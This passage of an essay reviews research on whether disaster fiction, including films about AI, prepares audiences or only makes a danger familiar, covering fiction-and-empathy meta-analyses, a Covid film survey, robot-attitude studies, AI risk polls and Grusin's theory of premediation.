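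Fodor's joke also implies that the predicaments in stories are too outlandish ever to come up. One reply is that readers learn the general pattern rather than the plot. When Bertram (2004) posted Fodor's passage on a blog, in *Wagner and evolutionary psychology*, one commenter corrected Fodor's summary of the opera and argued that the god Wotan faces quite an ordinary choice between power that may corrupt him and an easy life. That reading makes the story relevant to ordinary life, but it reduces the lesson to a maxim, "power may corrupt you", which people can learn without the operas.

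*Toward a Consilient Study of Literature* (Pinker, 2007) calls general advice such as "look before you leap" useless because everything depends on the details of the case. Chess experts don't get far by memorising rules of thumb, so they study the records of thousands of games. Pinker reports that some AI researchers think a reasoner does best to store whole cases in memory and, in a new situation, look for the most similar one. Fiction could easily add to that store, since writers can invent far more situations than anyone could live through. By then Pinker also allowed that fiction might be partly or wholly a "pleasure technology" that evolution never selected for.

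He wrote that it makes no difference whether the events in a story ever happened, provided the story keeps "some degree of fidelity to the causal structure of the real world". That condition matters a great deal for disaster stories. Every game in a chess expert's collection obeys the rules of chess, but nobody checks novels for causal accuracy, and there is no record of a machine takeover to check them against. A person who remembers many cases of one kind will also tend to recall one of them when something new happens, even if it fits badly.

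### Does reading fiction help people understand others?

The best-known experimental evidence appeared in the journal *Science* in 2013. David Comer Kidd and Emanuele Castano ran five experiments in which they randomly assigned people to read a short piece of literary fiction, something else such as popular fiction or nonfiction, or nothing. Participants then took tests of how well they could tell what other people were thinking or feeling. In one test, they looked at photographs of people's eyes and chose the word that best described each person's state of mind. Those who had read literary fiction tended to do better. Kidd and Castano suggested that literary writers leave more of their characters' inner lives for the reader to work out.

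In 2016 Maria Eugenia Panero and colleagues pooled the work of three research groups, with 792 participants in all, and found no such advantage from reading a few pages by a good writer. Kidd and Castano replied that the new study had departed from their methods. Two years later Dalya Samur and colleagues ran four more experiments and also failed to reproduce the result, which would have strongly supported the simulation theory.

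Single experiments are easy to pick to suit either side, so pooled results are a better guide. *Cognitive Effects and Correlates of Reading Fiction* (Wimmer, Currie and colleagues, 2024) summarises a 2018 analysis by Dodell-Feder and Tamir, which combined 14 experiments and found that reading fiction improved social understanding by 0.15 standard deviations. The paper's own analysis of 70 experiments found an average effect of 0.14, and the true average probably lies between 0.06 and 0.21. With an effect of 0.14, the typical fiction reader would do better than about 56 percent of the comparison group, compared with 50 percent if reading had no effect.

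Reading fiction does seem to have an effect, but it is small and narrow. Of the abilities that the 70 experiments measured, only empathy and the understanding of other minds improved significantly. Reading fiction also had a larger advantage over watching fiction than over reading nonfiction. Watching therefore seems to do less for these abilities than reading, and five of the six AI stories people cite most are films.

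The effect may not last, either. Most of the experiments in the 2018 analysis gave people one short text and tested them immediately afterwards. Wimmer and colleagues point out that a single sitting can't count as training, and report Mar's suggestion that a story temporarily puts readers in the frame of mind to think about people. Similarly, someone who has just heard a lot of French may follow the next French speaker more easily without having learned any new words.

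Wimmer, Currie and colleagues (2022) examined whether longer reading has a larger effect. They randomly assigned 104 people to read a whole book over seven days, and tested them before, afterwards and a week later. The groups showed no difference in how their social and moral thinking developed. The design is closer to how people actually read, and the result is discouraging, but a study of this size could miss an effect as small as 0.14.

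The 2024 analysis also covered 114 studies that compared people's lifelong reading habits with their abilities. Those who had read more fiction tended to have better cognitive skills, with a correlation of 0.16, and the link was strongest for verbal ability. Wimmer and colleagues say nobody yet knows whether the reading causes the skill. People who are already good with words presumably read more novels. *Testing correlates of lifetime exposure to print fiction following a multi-method approach* (Wimmer, Currie and Friend, 2021), a study of 150 university students, found no sign that those who had read more fiction were better at social or moral thinking.

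### Learning false facts from stories

Stories also teach readers things that are untrue. In 2003 the psychologist Elizabeth Marsh and colleagues gave students short stories containing both correct and incorrect claims about the world, and later tested their general knowledge. The correct claims helped students on the test, but those who had read an incorrect one were more likely to give it as their answer, even when it contradicted something fairly well known.

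Marsh and Lisa Fazio then looked for ways to prevent this, and in 2006 they reported that it was surprisingly difficult. Warning the students that the stories contained errors made no difference. Easier stories, which should have left readers with more attention for checking, didn't help either. Making the students press a key every time they noticed an error reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it, and people watching *The Terminator* are very unlikely to check for errors that deliberately.

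Mar and Oatley mention these experiments and describe the learning as largely automatic. They reply that fiction mainly conveys knowledge about people, and facts about the world only incidentally. That is a reasonable defence of a novel like *Madame Bovary*, but a disaster story has to get many facts about the world right if it is to prepare anyone. Wimmer and colleagues cite several other experiments in which readers picked up errors even though they knew that novelists make things up. One explanation they discuss is that people remember a claim but forget its source. They say it is still an open question whether the beliefs people get from fiction are more often right than wrong.

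The simulation theory gives no reason to expect that people learn truths and errors from fiction in different ways, which might have made it possible to stop only the errors. A weather program with a mistake in its physics still produces a forecast that looks as precise as a good one. Similarly, a novelist decides what leads to what, and the reader follows the consequences and feels their force whether or not the novelist is right about cause and effect. The reader may therefore gain something useful or remember a mistake after the same experience. Forecasters find out the next day whether it rained, but readers usually never find out whether a story was accurate, which is how a film convention such as the panicking crowd can survive for decades.

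Some of the errors come from the way people tell stories and are hard for even a careful writer to avoid. Mar and Oatley explain that everything in a well-made story is there for a reason. In a horror film the camera lingers on a poker by the fireplace because somebody will use it as a weapon, and in literature, unlike life, the weather is never a coincidence. This makes stories easy to follow, but it means that audiences practise noticing dangers that someone has already picked out for them. An engineer watching a real system has thousands of readings, almost all of them irrelevant, and nobody has picked out the one that matters. If threat simulation is supposed to make people quicker at recognising threats, the lack of practice at finding the relevant signs is a serious gap in the training.

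### How far the first premise stands

The first premise is true if it means only that audiences model the events in a story. They keep track of the situation, follow the characters' plans and react emotionally, and the failed replications don't cast doubt on that.

For the rest of the argument to work, fiction must help viewers reason better about cases that were *not* in the film. The experiments on social understanding are a fair test of this, since the eyes in the photographs don't belong to anyone in the stories. Fiction only just passes, and only on questions about what people think and feel. Studies of dreams and horror have not yet provided comparable evidence about danger.

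Stories about AI have a further difficulty because, as Mar and Oatley observe, novelists who make characters out of inanimate objects give them human personalities, desires and intentions. Audiences need this because they make sense of a story by asking what each character wants. They can answer that question for HAL. But Wiener worried about a machine that does exactly what it was told, with disastrous results. It would be better to ask what that machine's owners told it to do, and a viewer who is busy working out its motives may never ask.

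If fiction improves anyone's understanding of an AI disaster, it probably does so by helping them understand the people involved, such as why a crew trusts its computer for so long or why a lonely man believes what a machine tells him. *Ex Machina*, for example, may give viewers quite a good understanding of the young programmer but a poor one of Ava, the AI. Understanding the people could still be useful, since people will make many of the decisions that lead to a real accident.

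## Whether exposure to fiction produces preparedness or familiarity

Readers' skill at interpreting photographs of eyes is weak evidence of how they would behave in a disaster. A more direct test is whether people who have watched a lot of disaster films cope better than others in a real disaster. Psychologists had a chance to run roughly this test during the Covid-19 pandemic.

### Zombie films and the first weeks of Covid-19

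*Pandemic practice* (Scrivner, Johnson and colleagues, 2020) analysed answers from 310 Americans surveyed online in April 2020, about a month after the World Health Organization declared a pandemic. Participants reported which kinds of film they liked and how many pandemic films they had seen. The researchers grouped zombie, apocalyptic and alien-invasion films as "prepper" genres because all of these show society falling apart, as it might in a bad pandemic. Participants also rated how far they agreed with statements about how they were coping and how ready they had been.

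Fans of the prepper genres reported being better prepared. The regression coefficient was 0.11 (p = .014), equivalent to a correlation of only about 0.14 after controlling for the other factors in the analysis. These fans also reported less distress, such as sleeplessness and irritability. People who had never seen a pandemic film felt less prepared than those who had seen several. Horror fans also reported less distress, but they "did not feel more prepared", as Scrivner wrote in *Horror Fans Have More Fun During a Pandemic*.

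This pattern fits the simulation theory quite well. Scrivner and colleagues suggest that horror gives its fans practice in controlling fear, whatever the cause, while films about a collapsing society also contain information about how to manage in one. If film fans simply rated themselves highly on everything, the horror fans should also have claimed to be better prepared.

But nobody checked whether the people who felt prepared really were. The scale was meant to cover whether people had anticipated the pandemic, foreseen its effects and bought the right supplies early. A researcher could check the supplies directly, but it is harder to tell whether people anticipated the pandemic or just found it familiar. *Contagion*, a 2011 film about a deadly virus, became one of the most streamed films in America in the early weeks of the outbreak. Someone who had seen it might recognise the scenes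 on the news and feel that he had known this was coming, even if he had no more supplies than his neighbours.

The survey also can't show what caused what. Someone who already stockpiles food may enjoy zombie films because they make stockpiling seem sensible. Scrivner and colleagues allowed for age, sex, income, personality and a general liking for films, but not for an interest in survival skills. A fascination with danger is probably not enough to produce the result, because morbidly curious people, who like to learn about dangerous things, had seen more pandemic films than others but did not report being better prepared.

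The sample was small, and only 22 people said they had seen many pandemic films. Scrivner and colleagues also tested whether each of three characteristics (liking prepper films, liking horror and being morbidly curious) was linked to each of three outcomes. If none of those nine links were real, and the tests were independent, chance would still produce at least one result as strong as p = .014 about 12 percent of the time. This objection applies less to the result for people who had seen pandemic films, which was stronger (p = .003).

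In PsyPost's *Horror fandom linked to reduced psychological distress amid the COVID-19 pandemic* (2020), Scrivner said he was planning a further study of why horror fans coped better, and had launched another in several countries on whether they were more likely to wear masks and keep their distance. No published replication of the original survey is easy to find. The mask study would be a better test because it concerns what people did, and its result is hard to guess. Someone who has learned to stay calm may follow the rules carefully, or may see little need for them.

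### Killer robots and friendly ones

Researchers studying fiction about robots and AI have mostly asked whether it frightens people. In 2018 Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter published a study of American attitudes to autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets without a human decision. Campaigners for a ban call them "killer robots", and defenders of the weapons accuse the campaigners of scaring the public with science fiction. Young and Carpenter explain on the political science website Good Authority that both sides assumed science fiction films had an effect, but hardly anyone had checked.

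Young and Carpenter asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which popular science fiction they had seen, including several films and shows about killer robots. Half answered before giving their views on autonomous weapons, as a reminder of the fiction, and half answered afterwards. The study also tested whether calling the weapons "killer robots" changed people's views. Neither the reminder nor the label had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, and the reminder strengthened their opposition. But when respondents explained their fears in their own words, most gave moral, philosophical or tactical reasons, and only a few mentioned science fiction.

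Young and Carpenter conclude that Americans dislike these weapons mainly because of the weapons themselves. That may be right, but their experiment randomly assigned reminders, not films. Most Americans had known about the Terminator for decades, so a reminder could hardly add much to what they already felt. The films might have shaped everyone's opinions long before the survey, and the experiment would not have detected it. The heavy viewers of science fiction had chosen to watch it, perhaps because they already thought a lot about machines.

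Other researchers found that fiction made people *more* comfortable with robots. In *Science fiction reduces the eeriness of android robots* (2015), Mara and Appel had 75 people meet Telenoid, a humanlike robot, after reading a short story about it, a factual text or nothing. According to OnFiction (2015), a blog on the psychology of fiction, those who read the story found the robot more appealing and less eerie than the others did, and the story seemed to "prepare them for their interaction with the robot".

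The people who met Telenoid were prepared in the sense that they felt at ease. This may be all they needed, since Telenoid was not going to hurt them. But feeling at ease is a form of familiarity, and it could be a disadvantage with a machine that was about to do something dangerous. In an experiment by Appel and others, people who watched a full-length film about a humanoid robot ended up with a clearer understanding of humanoids than people who watched a different film. This is also a form of familiarity, since they presumably learned about humanoids as a screenwriter had imagined them.

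Sundar, Waddell and Jung (2016), in *The Hollywood robot syndrome*, surveyed 379 older adults, with an average age of 66, and found that those who could recall more robots from films were less anxious about robots. In a Penn State account of the research, Waddell said one of the most surprising results was that the type of robot did not seem to matter. The robots people recalled most often included both the obliging one in *Bicentennial Man* and the Terminator. The survey can't show that the films made people less anxious, since people who like technology probably watch more films about robots and remember them better. If the films did reduce anxiety, then even frightening stories can make a machine seem normal.

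These results don't really contradict Young and Carpenter's, since someone can be happy for a robot to fetch her pills and still not want one to choose targets. *The Social Impact of AI and Robot Representations in Science Fiction*, a Hungarian review of research published in English up to 2025, concludes that the effect of science fiction is not linear and depends heavily on context. The studies are all limited in that they measured how people felt about robots, not whether they could deal with one that went wrong.

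### Students who know the plot

In *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) studied how people use science fiction when they think about AI. They interviewed 60 university students in Budapest, half in 2021–22 and half in 2024–25, after chatbots had become common. None studied science or technology, and only 15 said they liked science fiction. The interviewers asked the students to imagine a very bad and a very good future with AI, and separately asked what they expected to happen.

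Fifty of the 60 students brought up science fiction without being asked. Only eight said it had not influenced them, though seven of those eight had mentioned it. Some knew the stories only from jokes and conversation. "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it," one said. When describing bad futures, many named a film and expected the interviewer to know the rest.

This is almost purely familiarity, and the students' view of the films made it less useful. They mostly thought the films exaggerated a real possibility, and they placed anything so extreme 100 or 200 years in the future. Vicsek and Pinter point out that people have less reason to act on a danger that seems so remote. They also suggest that people may dismiss a real concern because it resembles a film. If a safety researcher warned these students that an AI system might resist shutdown, some of them might take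 the warning less seriously because they had seen HAL do it.

The students had more trouble with good futures. Their bad futures had plots, with uprisings and machine dictatorships, but their good ones were mostly lists of conveniences, such as robots that wash the dishes. Vicsek and Pinter call this an "imagination gap" and worry that people can't work towards a future they can't picture. The gap may matter for preparedness too. To prepare for a disaster, people have to imagine it going fairly well, with someone noticing the fault in time and knowing whom to call, and the films rarely show that.

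In the later interviews, students who had used chatbots relied less on films and talked more about misinformation, jobs and unfair decisions by AI. Some thought that using AI had shown them how much the films exaggerated, while others thought its rapid progress made the films more believable. Sixty students in one city don't represent the public, and the interviewers themselves brought up the distant future, which people have almost no way to picture except through films. Still, the interviews suggest that everyday experience can displace fiction fairly quickly.

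### What worry shows

In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64 percent of US adults said AI was developing too fast, and 8 percent said too slowly. In a Quinnipiac poll from that September, which Our World in Data included in a November comparison of surveys, 73 percent were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

These large majorities are reporting a feeling, and someone who is very concerned about AI may not know what a company should do when its system starts behaving strangely, or what she should do herself. Worry could still be useful if it led voters to support safety laws, as most Americans in 1960 supported the idea of public fallout shelters.

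It is also unclear how much of the worry comes from fiction. *The Terminator* came out in 1984, so its influence alone can't explain any recent change in opinion, and opinion may not have changed much. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) cites a 2023 poll in which 70 percent of US voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Although this result sounds similar to Quinnipiac's, the two can't establish a trend, because agreeing that something should be a priority is different from being concerned about it.

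People also worry about AI for reasons other than fiction, and a single non-fiction event can affect their opinions. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience at a Harvard event in March 2026 where Soares, who runs an institute that warns about AI, argued that advanced AI could cause human extinction, and Kestin put counterarguments to him. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after, the average estimate of the chance that AI would wipe out or permanently disempower humanity rose by only about 6 percentage points. The median rose from 50 to 70 percent, but this overstates the shift because people chose from broad ranges and most did not change their answer. Of the 15 who had heard little about the subject before, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them.

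The audience had chosen to attend a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and some may have felt that they ought to look persuaded. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) studied a less committed group, 97 Americans who answered questions before and after reading articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Afterwards they viewed AI's effect on society less positively and had less confidence that safety tests work. The results were inconclusive on whether the articles changed their views about humans losing control of AI, the danger that films depict most often.

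The two studies show that arguments and news reports, which have been plentiful lately, can cause worry. Neither study used fiction, so they can't show that films have no effect. Fiction probably shapes what people picture when they say they are worried, which polls don't record. To measure how much of the worry itself comes from fiction, researchers would need a group of people who had never come across these stories. Such people would probably be hard to find, since even the student who hadn't seen the film was influenced by it.

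### Bringing a risk close

A film about Los Angeles in ruins is not about the viewer's own job or family, so Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (*The As-If Machine*, 2026) built an AI system that helps people write stories about their own lives. A participant fills in a form about her life, and the system uses her answers to write the opening of a story in which something goes wrong. She continues it in her own words for six or seven minutes, while the system suggests phrases she can accept or ignore.

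Two experiments tested the system. The first, with 1,007 people, used a story in which the participant had to wait 14 months to see a medical specialist because of cuts to science funding. The second, with 894 people, used a story in which a cyberattack on satellites disrupted the participant's daily life. In each experiment, one comparison group read a ready-made story on a related subject, and another used the system to write about something irrelevant, such as meeting a celebrity.

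Writing about their own lives made people feel closer to the risk, and by almost the same amount each time. Compared with the ready-made story, the effect was 0.36 standard deviations for science funding and 0.38 for satellites. But the effect on their views about policy varied a great deal:

| | Science funding | Satellite attack |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness, against a ready-made story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
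| Closeness, against irrelevant writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Policy views, against a ready-made story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Policy views, against irrelevant writing | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.67 |

Ashkinaze and colleagues think the difference arose because most people already had opinions about science funding but few had any about satellite security. They did not test this directly, but if they are right, a story about AI would have influenced policy views more before AI became a political issue than it would now.

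About a third of participants' positive comments on the satellite story were about how much people depend on satellites without knowing it, for instance when they pay by card. Almost a quarter described rehearsing what they would do. Both responses are closer to preparedness than fear is. Someone who realises she couldn't buy food without a card may start to keep some cash at home. But Ashkinaze and colleagues measured everything immediately after the story and relied on what people said, so we don't know whether anyone did.

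Some participants became so absorbed in their own predicament that they lost sight of the policy. Others complained that the satellite story showed the disruption but did not explain how an attack caused it or how better security could have prevented it. The same complaint applies to most films about AI. *The Terminator* shows in detail what it is like to run from a killing machine, but not what anyone should have done differently when connecting Skynet to the weapons.

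### Frightened, but with no emergency kit

Virtual reality is more intense than film, and it puts people in the middle of the disaster. Mori, Yamazaki and Haruna (2026), in *Bridging the Awareness–Action Gap in Disaster Preparedness*, had 12 nursing students in Japan spend about half an hour in a virtual flood and landslide. None of them had been in a real disaster. In interviews afterwards, they described fear, helplessness and a sense that this could happen to them. One said that until then disasters had been something she saw on television.

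But their new awareness did not reliably lead to action. One student thought she should put together an emergency kit, but added, "I still haven't done it". Another said her family had never really talked about disasters. Two of the older students said people who keep hearing about disasters get used to them and feel less urgency. If they are right, more disaster stories may not lead to more preparation.

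Mori and colleagues explain the gap with protection motivation theory. In this theory, people make two judgements before they protect themselves. In threat appraisal, they judge how serious a threat is and how likely it is to affect them. In coping appraisal, they judge whether any action would work and whether they are capable of taking it. The simulation made the threat more vivid but left many students doubtful that they could cope. One said she had not known which route was safe and had felt that it might be too late whatever she did.

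The study is small and has no comparison group, and one of its three authors works for the company that made the simulation. Mori and colleagues also did not check months later who had bought a kit, so they can't say how many students eventually acted. Their evidence shows how students experience the gap better than it shows how common the gap is. They recommend combining virtual reality with skills training, which would make it much closer to a rehearsal.

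The gap is likely to be wider for AI than for floods. A family worried about flooding can move its documents upstairs and locate the nearest high ground. A viewer frightened by *Colossus* has no obvious equivalent. He could write to his representative, but he may not know what to ask for, and he won't learn that from the film. If protection motivation theory is right, a frightening story with no workable response may do little to prepare people, however many see it.

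### How to measure the difference

Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon (2025), in *The Science Fiction Science Method*, propose experiments that simulate a future technology, assign people to different versions of it, and measure how they behave as well as what they think. They admit that such studies face serious threats to their validity, and believe this is why experimenters have been reluctant to do them. People in a simulation know, for example, that nothing terrible will happen, but a simulated task would still reveal more about preparedness than another questionnaire about fear.

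Researchers could randomly assign people to watch a film about AI, a documentary that covers the same dangers, or an unrelated film. A fourth group could practise supervising an AI system, with someone to correct their mistakes. If the film did no better than the documentary, the story itself would have added nothing. The practice group would show how much improvement was possible. Three months later, everyone would take the same tests:

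| Test | If the film only made AI familiar | If the film prepared people |
|---|---|---|
| Describe how an AI system might go wrong | They retell the film | They also describe faults that were not in it |
| Supervise an AI assistant and stop it when it makes a serious mistake | They stop it more often, whether or not it is making a mistake | They stop more mistakes without stopping more harmless actions |
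| Say what should happen next | They express alarm | They name a useful step and someone who could take it |
| Decide whether to attend a free training session | They say they will go | They go |

The supervision test should count both the mistakes people stop and the harmless actions they interrupt. Suppose that people who saw the unrelated film stop 60 percent of the assistant's mistakes and interrupt 35 percent of its harmless actions. Those who saw the AI film stop 80 percent of the mistakes but interrupt 60 percent of the harmless actions. The AI film would have made people more suspicious of everything the assistant does, but no better at telling which of its actions are dangerous. A researcher who counted only the mistakes would wrongly report that the film had worked.

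Psychologists use a measure called d′ ("d prime") to separate suspicion from skill. They convert both percentages into positions on a normal curve and subtract the figure for false alarms from the figure for correct detections. In this invented example, d′ is about 0.64 for people who saw the unrelated film and 0.59 for those who saw the AI film, so the AI film did not improve their judgement. Greater suspicion could still help if missed mistakes did serious harm and interruptions caused little disruption. But in an office where the assistant did thousands of harmless things a day, people would probably soon tire of false alarms and stop checking its work.

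The assistant's mistakes should also look different from the ones in the film. If the film is about a machine that lies to its crew, the assistant should make some of its mistakes by following a badly worded instruction too literally. Otherwise a high score might show only that people remembered the film.

An experiment like this would measure only individuals. To study institutions, researchers could run unannounced drills at several companies that use AI and time how long each takes to notice a fault, find someone with the authority to act, and shut the system down. Some of these companies, chosen at random, would then hold a film night and a discussion, and the researchers would repeat the drill six months later. They should also compare each company's written shutdown procedures before and after, because a better procedure would still protect the company after the people who saw the film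 had left.

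## Premediation, or showing possible futures in advance

People see similar pictures of the future in the news and at the cinema over many years, and an experiment on a single film would miss any effect that builds up this way. The American media scholar Richard Grusin built a theory about this kind of effect, which he introduced in a 2004 article and developed in a book, *Premediation: Affect and Mediality After 9/11* (2010). He coined the term "premediation" and uses it for the way media show many possible futures before any of them happens. His main claim is that premediation changes public "affect" (roughly, mood, including bodily feelings such as tension), whether or not anyone learns anything from it.

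### From remediation to premediation

In *Remediation* (1999), Grusin and Jay David Bolter had earlier argued that new media rework older media, as email reworks the letter, in two opposite ways. Some media are meant to make people forget that they are looking at a medium. In *A Remediated, Premediated, and Transmediated Conversation with Richard Grusin (Part Three)* (Jenkins, 2011), Grusin traces this back at least to the invention of linear perspective, when painters began to treat the canvas as a window. Other media draw attention to themselves by presenting many things at once, like a cable news screen divided between several pictures.

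In *From remediation to premediation*, an interview with Corrêa (2013), Grusin said that live coverage had become the "gold standard" of news by the end of the twentieth century, culminating in the broadcasts of 9/11. Viewers watched the attacks happen with nothing to prepare them. He argues that news organisations then gave more attention to what might happen next, at first to avoid another such experience. They began to rework the future in the way they had reworked the past, and audiences now see versions of an event in maps, interviews and simulations before it happens.

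Grusin doesn't claim that journalists stopped reporting the past. He also uses the word premediation for imagining future media, as when a film shows how people will use computers in fifty years, and for everyday anticipation, as when someone posts a photo and keeps checking whether her friends have commented. He thinks the everyday kind is the most powerful.

### Many futures and a low level of fear

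University of Maryland's *The Video Game Metaphor, Premediation* quotes Grusin's explanation that premediating the weather would mean imagining every kind of weather that could conceivably come, so that none of it was a surprise. A forecaster, by contrast, tries to be right about tomorrow's weather. Grusin also compares premediation to designing a video game, where the designer maps out many things players could do, but the rules and rewards encourage some of them more than others.

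The Maryland essay objects that a game has a desired outcome, winning, while premediation has none. This seems to confuse the player with the designer, who needn't care who wins. But the comparison is awkward for Grusin, because a large number of imagined futures could be narrow in the same way a game is. A game can offer thousands of moves and still leave out most of what people might do, because the designer decided what to allow.

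In *Remediating 9/11* (2010), a chapter of the book, Grusin contrasts predicting the future with premediating it. People who predict the future treat it as settled, or about to be, while people who premediate it treat it as a set of potentialities that affect the present whether or not they come about. Suppose a city hears for a week that a hurricane may hit it, and then the storm turns out to sea. The forecasters would check whether they had given reasonable odds, but Grusin would be more interested in the week when people slept badly, bought batteries and left the television on.

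In *Premediation*, a review of the book, Parikka welcomes this idea but wants more discussion of it. Grusin borrows the philosopher Gilles Deleuze's notion of the virtual, an open-ended field from which events that nobody has listed may emerge. News media mostly produce lists of specific scenarios, and Parikka warns of a constant danger that the open-ended notion will be reduced to such a list.

Grusin thinks all these futures are meant to protect people. Parikka quotes his statement that premediation helps "maintain a low level of fear in the present" and so prevents another media shock like 9/11. Mohr (2010), in *Premediating the Future in an Era of Securitization*, calls it a paradox that media should reduce collective anxiety by invoking the worst. Grusin also believes that premediation keeps promoting insecurity while it promises security, so the people it protects from complete surprise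 never quite relax.

His evidence for this is media coverage, and he did not measure how frightened anyone was. The Japanese nursing students who thought people get used to hearing about disasters might have agreed with him, but they were describing a loss of urgency, which would be dangerous in a real flood.

### Why the Iraq war seemed inevitable

Grusin's main example is the run-up to the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, when American media presented one military or political scenario after another. According to Barreneche (2011), Grusin argued in *Premediation* that the number of scenarios made the war seem inevitable, and that it mattered little which scenarios they were or whether they came true. Presumably this worked because most of the scenarios involved war, so people could argue about how it would go without considering whether it would happen.

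As evidence for his argument, Grusin (2014), in *Premediation and Social Justice (1)*, notes that people in many countries held enormous protests in February 2003, but there was much less uproar when the invasion of Iraq began. When he presented the argument in Europe that spring, most of those who had protested told him they had felt even at the time that protesting was futile, as if the war had already started.

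This testimony is weak evidence for the theory. The protesters were responding to a talk about why the war had felt inevitable, which may have influenced their memories. They may also have judged, correctly, that the American and British governments had made up their minds. Anyone who knew how many troops were on their way to the Gulf could have reached that conclusion without seeing scenarios on television.

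In February 2012 Grusin applied the theory to a war that the American government was arguing against. *Obama Premediates War With Iran By Discouraging It* (on the same blog page as *Coda on Premediation and Preemption*, 2012) discusses a front-page New York Times article about a possible Israeli attack on Iran's nuclear facilities. To explain how difficult an attack would be, the article had to describe how many planes Israel would need, what routes they could fly and how they would refuel. Grusin thought these details made the attack more tangible. He concluded that people can premediate a war by opposing it, because they produce the same warlike mood as its supporters. When asked, he said that anti-war protests do this too.

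Grusin is partly right, since it is hard to oppose a war without mentioning it. But the claim that both sides produce the same mood goes much further, and he does not compare people who heard the case for an attack with people who heard the case against it. An article about refuelling problems may well have persuaded some readers that the attack was a bad idea.

### The 9/11 Commission and the failure of imagination

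*Foresight—and Hindsight* (2004), a chapter of the official American report on 9/11, identifies government failures of imagination, policy, capabilities and management. The 9/11 Commission's chairman, Thomas Kean, said the attacks revealed "above all, a failure of imagination", according to the Los Angeles Times' *9/11 Report Assails Failures*. The Commission wanted the government to find a way of "routinizing, even bureaucratizing, the exercise of imagination".

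The details in the chapter complicate the diagnosis. The Commission wrote that a suicide hijacking was "imaginable, and imagined". In August 1999 analysts at the Federal Aviation Administration included one in a short list of scenarios, but judged it unlikely because dead hijackers could not bargain for the release of prisoners. Military planners at NORAD, which defends North American airspace, considered an exercise scenario in which a hijacked airliner from overseas crashed into the Pentagon. They dropped it as unrealistic and as a distraction from the exercise's main subject, a war in Korea.

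Richard Clarke, the White House official in charge of counterterrorism, had worried about aircraft since at least 1996. He told the Commission that he owed this awareness more to Tom Clancy's novels than to warnings from the intelligence services. Clancy's *Debt of Honor* (1994) ends with a pilot crashing an airliner into the Capitol. Clarke's case is a very good example of fiction alerting the right person to a real danger. Yet the Commission found that he "did not, or could not" press the government to strengthen defences against hijacking. The novels had not given him a way to make other agencies act.

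Clarke also held an exercise in 1998, in which he asked officials what they would do if terrorists loaded a Learjet with explosives in Atlanta and flew it towards Washington. The Pentagon's representatives said they could send up fighters but would need the president's authority to shoot, and there was no mechanism for getting it. Up to that point this was a real rehearsal, because it involved people who might have to respond and exposed a specific fault in their arrangements. However, it ended without a clear solution, and they did not correct the fault.

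Imagining an attack was only the first step in the Commission's own remedy, which drew on a method that intelligence analysts had developed over decades for anticipating surprise attacks. They would work out how an enemy might attack, decide what signs would give the plan away, look for those signs, and put up defences. Analysts who applied this method to suicide hijacking would have seen that terrorists needed someone who could fly a large jet, and that flight training was therefore an obvious sign to look for. In July 2001 an FBI report raised the possibility that terrorists were taking flying lessons in Arizona, and in August agents arrested Zacarias Moussaoui after he behaved suspiciously at a flight school in Minnesota. But the warning system had not been set up to treat such news as important.

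The Commission admitted that all this is easier to see in hindsight. Clarke estimated that there were tens or even hundreds of thousands of warnings of terrorist threats, so one more imagined plot could easily have gone unnoticed.

Grusin took up the question again in December 2009, after Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab tried to blow up an airliner bound for Detroit on Christmas Day. He thought newspapers misdescribed the intelligence agencies' failure when they complained that the agencies had not "connected the dots". In his view, the agencies were searching their data for a plot that already existed, as if there were a single future to discover, when they should also have used the data to imagine as many future plots as they could. Abdulmutallab's father had visited the American embassy in Nigeria because he was worried about his son's radicalisation. Officials treated the visit as a piece of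 data, and it did not set off an alert. Grusin thought it might have if they had taken the father's worry seriously as a feeling about what could happen.

A reader replied that large bureaucracies are incapable of imagination, and that he feared what a security agency might do if it acted without evidence from the past. Grusin answered that he too had reservations about premediation as a security strategy. Those reservations were well founded, because many parents worry about their sons, and an agency that acted on every such worry would harass many innocent people. Grusin offered no equivalent to the Commission's method, which uses evidence to narrow the possibilities that imagination has produced.

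### Stories in the security services

The political scientist Marieke de Goede, in *Beyond risk* (2008), had already examined premediation as something security agencies do deliberately. She argues that it uses the language of risk but also goes beyond it. An insurer can calculate the risk of a house fire from records of thousands of fires. An official may talk about the risk of a new kind of terrorist attack in the same way, but has no such records and has to imagine the attack. De Goede adds that this use of imagination feeds desire as well as anxiety.

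Weber's *Expanding technosecurity culture* describes FESTOS, a European Union research project that wrote short stories about how criminals and terrorists might use new technologies. In one of them, a swarm of artificial insects stings an eleven-year-old girl on her father's organic farm. The project deliberately included "wild cards", which are unlikely events that would do great damage.

Weber doubts that this makes agencies more imaginative. She thinks their daily work often amounts to recombining familiar scenarios, and that they tend to respond with more surveillance whatever the scenario. She also argues that imagining threats can create them. As governments put more money into security research, for instance, more laboratories handled dangerous pathogens, which increased the chance that one would escape or be stolen. Her evidence shows that this can happen, but not whether the research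 prevented more harm than it risked.

### How premediation differs from rehearsal

People rehearse by practising a response and correcting it. Premediation requires neither, and Grusin distinguishes it from "prediction or preparation or planning". A viewer who has watched many reports about a possible attack may feel less shocked if it happens but still not know where to go.

Grusin struggled to separate the two when Hurricane Sandy approached the US east coast in October 2012. On the day it made landfall, he wrote that premediation could not prevent damage and only prepared people "affectively". The next day, in *Coda on Premediation and Preemption*, he conceded that this "seems plain wrong", because governments and broadcasters were obviously trying to save lives. Officials had closed roads, schools and subways a full day before the storm. Grusin concluded that premediation had produced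 these closures too, by creating some of the disaster's effects in advance.

Treating the coverage and the closures separately would be clearer. A city can close its subway in time if it is prepared, meaning that someone has the authority to do it and a procedure to follow. The coverage made the storm vivid, which may have made people more willing to accept the closures or leave their homes. If so, premediation supports preparedness when frightened people also have instructions they can follow. New Yorkers who watched three days of storm coverage had not rehearsed an evacuation, but they at least knew that officials wanted them to leave and which trains had stopped running.

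### Objections to the theory

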